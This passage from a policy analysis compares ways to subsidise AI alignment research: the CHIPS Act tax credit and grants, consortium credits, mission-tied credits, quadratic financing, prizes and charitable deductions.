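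Congress knew the maximum cost of the grants and loans, but the cost of the credit is much harder to estimate. The Cato Institute, which wants the credit to expire, puts it at more than $70 billion, based on official estimates. But the two estimates it cites, $24.3 billion for the original credit and $14.9 billion for the increase to 35%, add up to only $39.2 billion. Officials later raised their estimate for 2025 by about 20%. Applying that increase to the whole original credit would bring the total to about $44 billion.

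The $70 billion figure is Cato's inference. The true cost could be that high or higher, since one outside estimate for the expanded credit is $205.6 billion, though Cato thinks that is probably too high. With estimates this far apart, Congress knew little about what it was committing to.

Both programmes mainly benefited large companies. Cato found 19 listed companies that had disclosed what they received or expected from the credit, which came to at least $14.7 billion. Intel accounted for two-thirds of that total, and four companies, including Intel, for 90%. These shares are unreliable because some of the largest recipients, such as Samsung, don't file US accounts. An alignment credit would probably also go mostly to a few companies, since few have large alignment teams. A grant programme can cap what each recipient gets.

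Neither the grant nor the tax credit is clearly faster. A company could include the credit in its plans as soon as the law passed, while a grant applicant had to wait for officials to decide. But a company can claim the credit only once its factory is in service, so it has to finance construction first. A factory that starts construction in 2026 can still qualify if it opens ten years later.

Cato's case that most of the factories didn't need a subsidy rests largely on timing. Spending on building electronics factories had already risen from an annual rate of $7 billion in early 2021 to $45 billion in August 2022, when the Act became law. However, the figures include battery plants, and companies could still have cancelled or shrunk factories they had announced. Grants also went mostly to factories that were already planned, even though officials could choose which projects to fund. In one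 analysis that Cato cites, 65% of the grant money that could be matched to projects went to factories that companies had announced before the law passed.

The comparison probably makes an alignment credit look easier to budget for than it would be. An inspector can check that a chip factory makes chips. If the factory credit is hard to budget for, an alignment credit could be even harder, because companies could also relabel capability research as alignment research.

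### Ways to share the choice

Hemel and Ouellette's question of who decides has other possible answers besides officials and companies. The last column of the table refers to the three-project example, in which project A needs no subsidy, B needs a modest one, and C is worth little to any company.

| Design | Who chooses the research | Who bears the risk of failure | Projects it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
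| Credit for paying universities or consortia | Companies, from what outside researchers offer | Mostly the companies | B, and C if enough companies share the cost |
| Credit tied to an agency's mission | An agency chooses the field and companies choose the projects | Mostly the companies | B, but also A if the field is too broad |
| Quadratic financing | Developers, whose contributions direct public money | Mostly the public, if many developers contribute | B, and C if many developers value it |
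| Prize | Officials choose the result and teams choose the method | The teams | B, and C if there is a good test of success |
| Charitable deduction | Donors | Donors and the public | C, and B if a nonprofit can do it |

### Paying universities and consortia

The US research credit already favours some shared research. A company can normally count 65% of what it pays outside researchers towards the credit, but 75% if the money goes to a nonprofit research consortium working for that company and at least one unrelated taxpayer. Companies can also claim 20% of what they pay to an energy research consortium, which must have at least five unrelated contributors, none paying more than half. A separate provision covers payments to universities for basic research with no specific commercial objective. Companies have made little use of the university and energy provisions.

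A consortium helps because its members can take one another's benefits into account. Project B costs $10 million and is worth $8 million to one company. If a rival would gain $3 million from the results, the two companies could profitably do the project together without a subsidy.

Project C is worth only $1 million to each developer. With a 25% credit on the full payment, it would cost the members $7.5 million, so eight developers would have to join, or nine if only 75% of the payment counted. There may not be that many frontier developers, and each would prefer to let the others pay if the consortium planned to publish its results. Congress could limit this free-riding by giving the credit only to consortia with several members, as it does for energy research.

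### Credits tied to an agency's mission

The Belfer Center's *Supporting a Public Purpose in Research & Development*, a 2021 policy brief, proposes an extra tax credit for companies whose researchers work on problems that a government agency has chosen. Officials, companies and scientists would set the priorities together, for example through the White House council that coordinates federal research. Companies would choose the projects and the staff. The brief suggests testing the idea on the US government's national AI initiative.

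The credit would be a fixed amount for each researcher. If it were $50,000, it would cover a quarter of a $200,000 salary but only 5% of a $1 million salary. That would favour cheaper teams, and a pay rise wouldn't increase the credit. But companies could still bid up pay as they competed for more staff. The Belfer Center cites a Dutch research incentive that had a "wage effect of 25%" because companies used some of the money to attract top scientists.

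Young companies could save their credits for later years, use them as collateral for a loan, or pass them on to a buyer. These options would help an alignment start-up that doesn't yet owe tax, though a bank would presumably lend less than the credits' face value.

The agency's priorities, like any list of qualifying topics, would need to be fairly narrow, or developers would claim the credit for projects like A. Whether the priorities were narrow or broad, the credit would not lead a company to do project C, because the company would still have to pay most of the cost.

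### Matching funds under quadratic financing

Under quadratic financing, developers contribute to the research projects they like, and the government tops up each project by a formula that rewards broad support. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes this for safety research. The method comes from Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl. If the contributions to a project are c₁, c₂ and so on:

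total funding = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

The government pays the difference between this total and what the developers contributed. Suppose developers contribute $1 million between them:

| Contributors | Each gives | Total funding | Government pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| 2 | $500,000 | $2 million | $1 million |
| 5 | $200,000 | $5 million | $4 million |
| 10 | $100,000 | $10 million | $9 million |

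A project that only one developer wants gets no public money, which rules out most projects like A. Ten developers could fund project C by contributing $100,000 each.

The formula also discourages free-riding. If one of the ten developers dropped out, it would save $100,000, but total funding would fall by $1.9 million, to $8.1 million. If each developer gains 10 cents from every dollar of funding, the developer that dropped out would lose $190,000 in benefits.

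This works more generally. Let S be the sum of the square roots of the developers' contributions. An extra dollar from a developer that has given c raises total funding by about S/√c dollars. If each dollar of funding is worth v to that developer, it will keep contributing until v × S/√c = 1, or v = √c/S. Adding up v for all the developers gives S/S = 1. They therefore stop when another dollar of funding is worth exactly one dollar to them combined, which is the best level of funding for the group.

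The calculation ignores everyone outside the group. To address this, Trout proposes requiring developers to buy disaster insurance from the government, priced according to experts' estimates of the risk. Research that makes a disaster less likely would then save developers money, even if the victims would have been outside the group. The insurance fees would also pay for the top-ups. Without something like this, developers would have no reason to count the $99 million that project C is worth to other people.

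Quadratic financing is also vulnerable to cheating, as Trout acknowledges. A developer that secretly split a $1 million contribution among ten front companies would get $9 million from the government instead of nothing. Developers could also trade favours. If five of them each had a favourite project and each gave $200,000 to every one of the five, each would spend $1 million and get a $5 million project. The government would pay $20 million, even if all five projects were like A. Trout expects projects to need little vetting, but with so few developers, officials would probably have to check at least that the projects weren't ordinary product development.

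### Prizes for specified results

A prize lets officials describe the result they want without choosing a team or a method. For example, they could hide 100 harmful behaviours in a set of AI models and reward the first team whose software finds at least 95. Anyone could enter, including people a grant panel would have rejected.

A team that spends $10 million on a project with a 20% chance of success, and earns nothing else from it, needs a $50 million prize to break even on average, because the prize has to cover the risk of failure. A government could offer small grants to help universities and start-ups that can't afford to lose $10 million.

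Prizes can suit theoretical work because mathematicians can check a proof. If officials could state a theorem that would make future AI systems safer, a prize could reward a project like C. But it is hard to know which theorem to ask for. A team could win by proving a theorem that turns out not to apply to real systems, or by building software that finds only the sort of behaviour that officials know how to hide.

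### Tax deductions for donations

People who donate to an alignment nonprofit can often deduct the gift from their taxable income. If the deduction saves a donor 35 cents per dollar, a $10 million gift costs the donor $6.5 million and the government $3.5 million. The donor chooses the nonprofit and can specify a project. The nonprofit only has to qualify as a charity, so officials don't have to judge the research or define alignment.

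This can pay for project C, because a donor may care about the $100 million benefit to society and doesn't need to make a profit. It is less likely to pay for project A, because US charities aren't supposed to serve a company's private interests. Donors can also back an unusual idea quickly, though they may make worse choices than a panel of experts would.

The deduction helps companies less. A developer with no taxable income saves no tax by donating, and since 2026 a profitable US company can deduct only the part of its gifts that exceeds 1% of its taxable income. Even for individuals, the government pays its share whether or not the deduction affected the decision to give. If the donor would have given the full $10 million anyway, the government's $3.5 million pays for no additional research.
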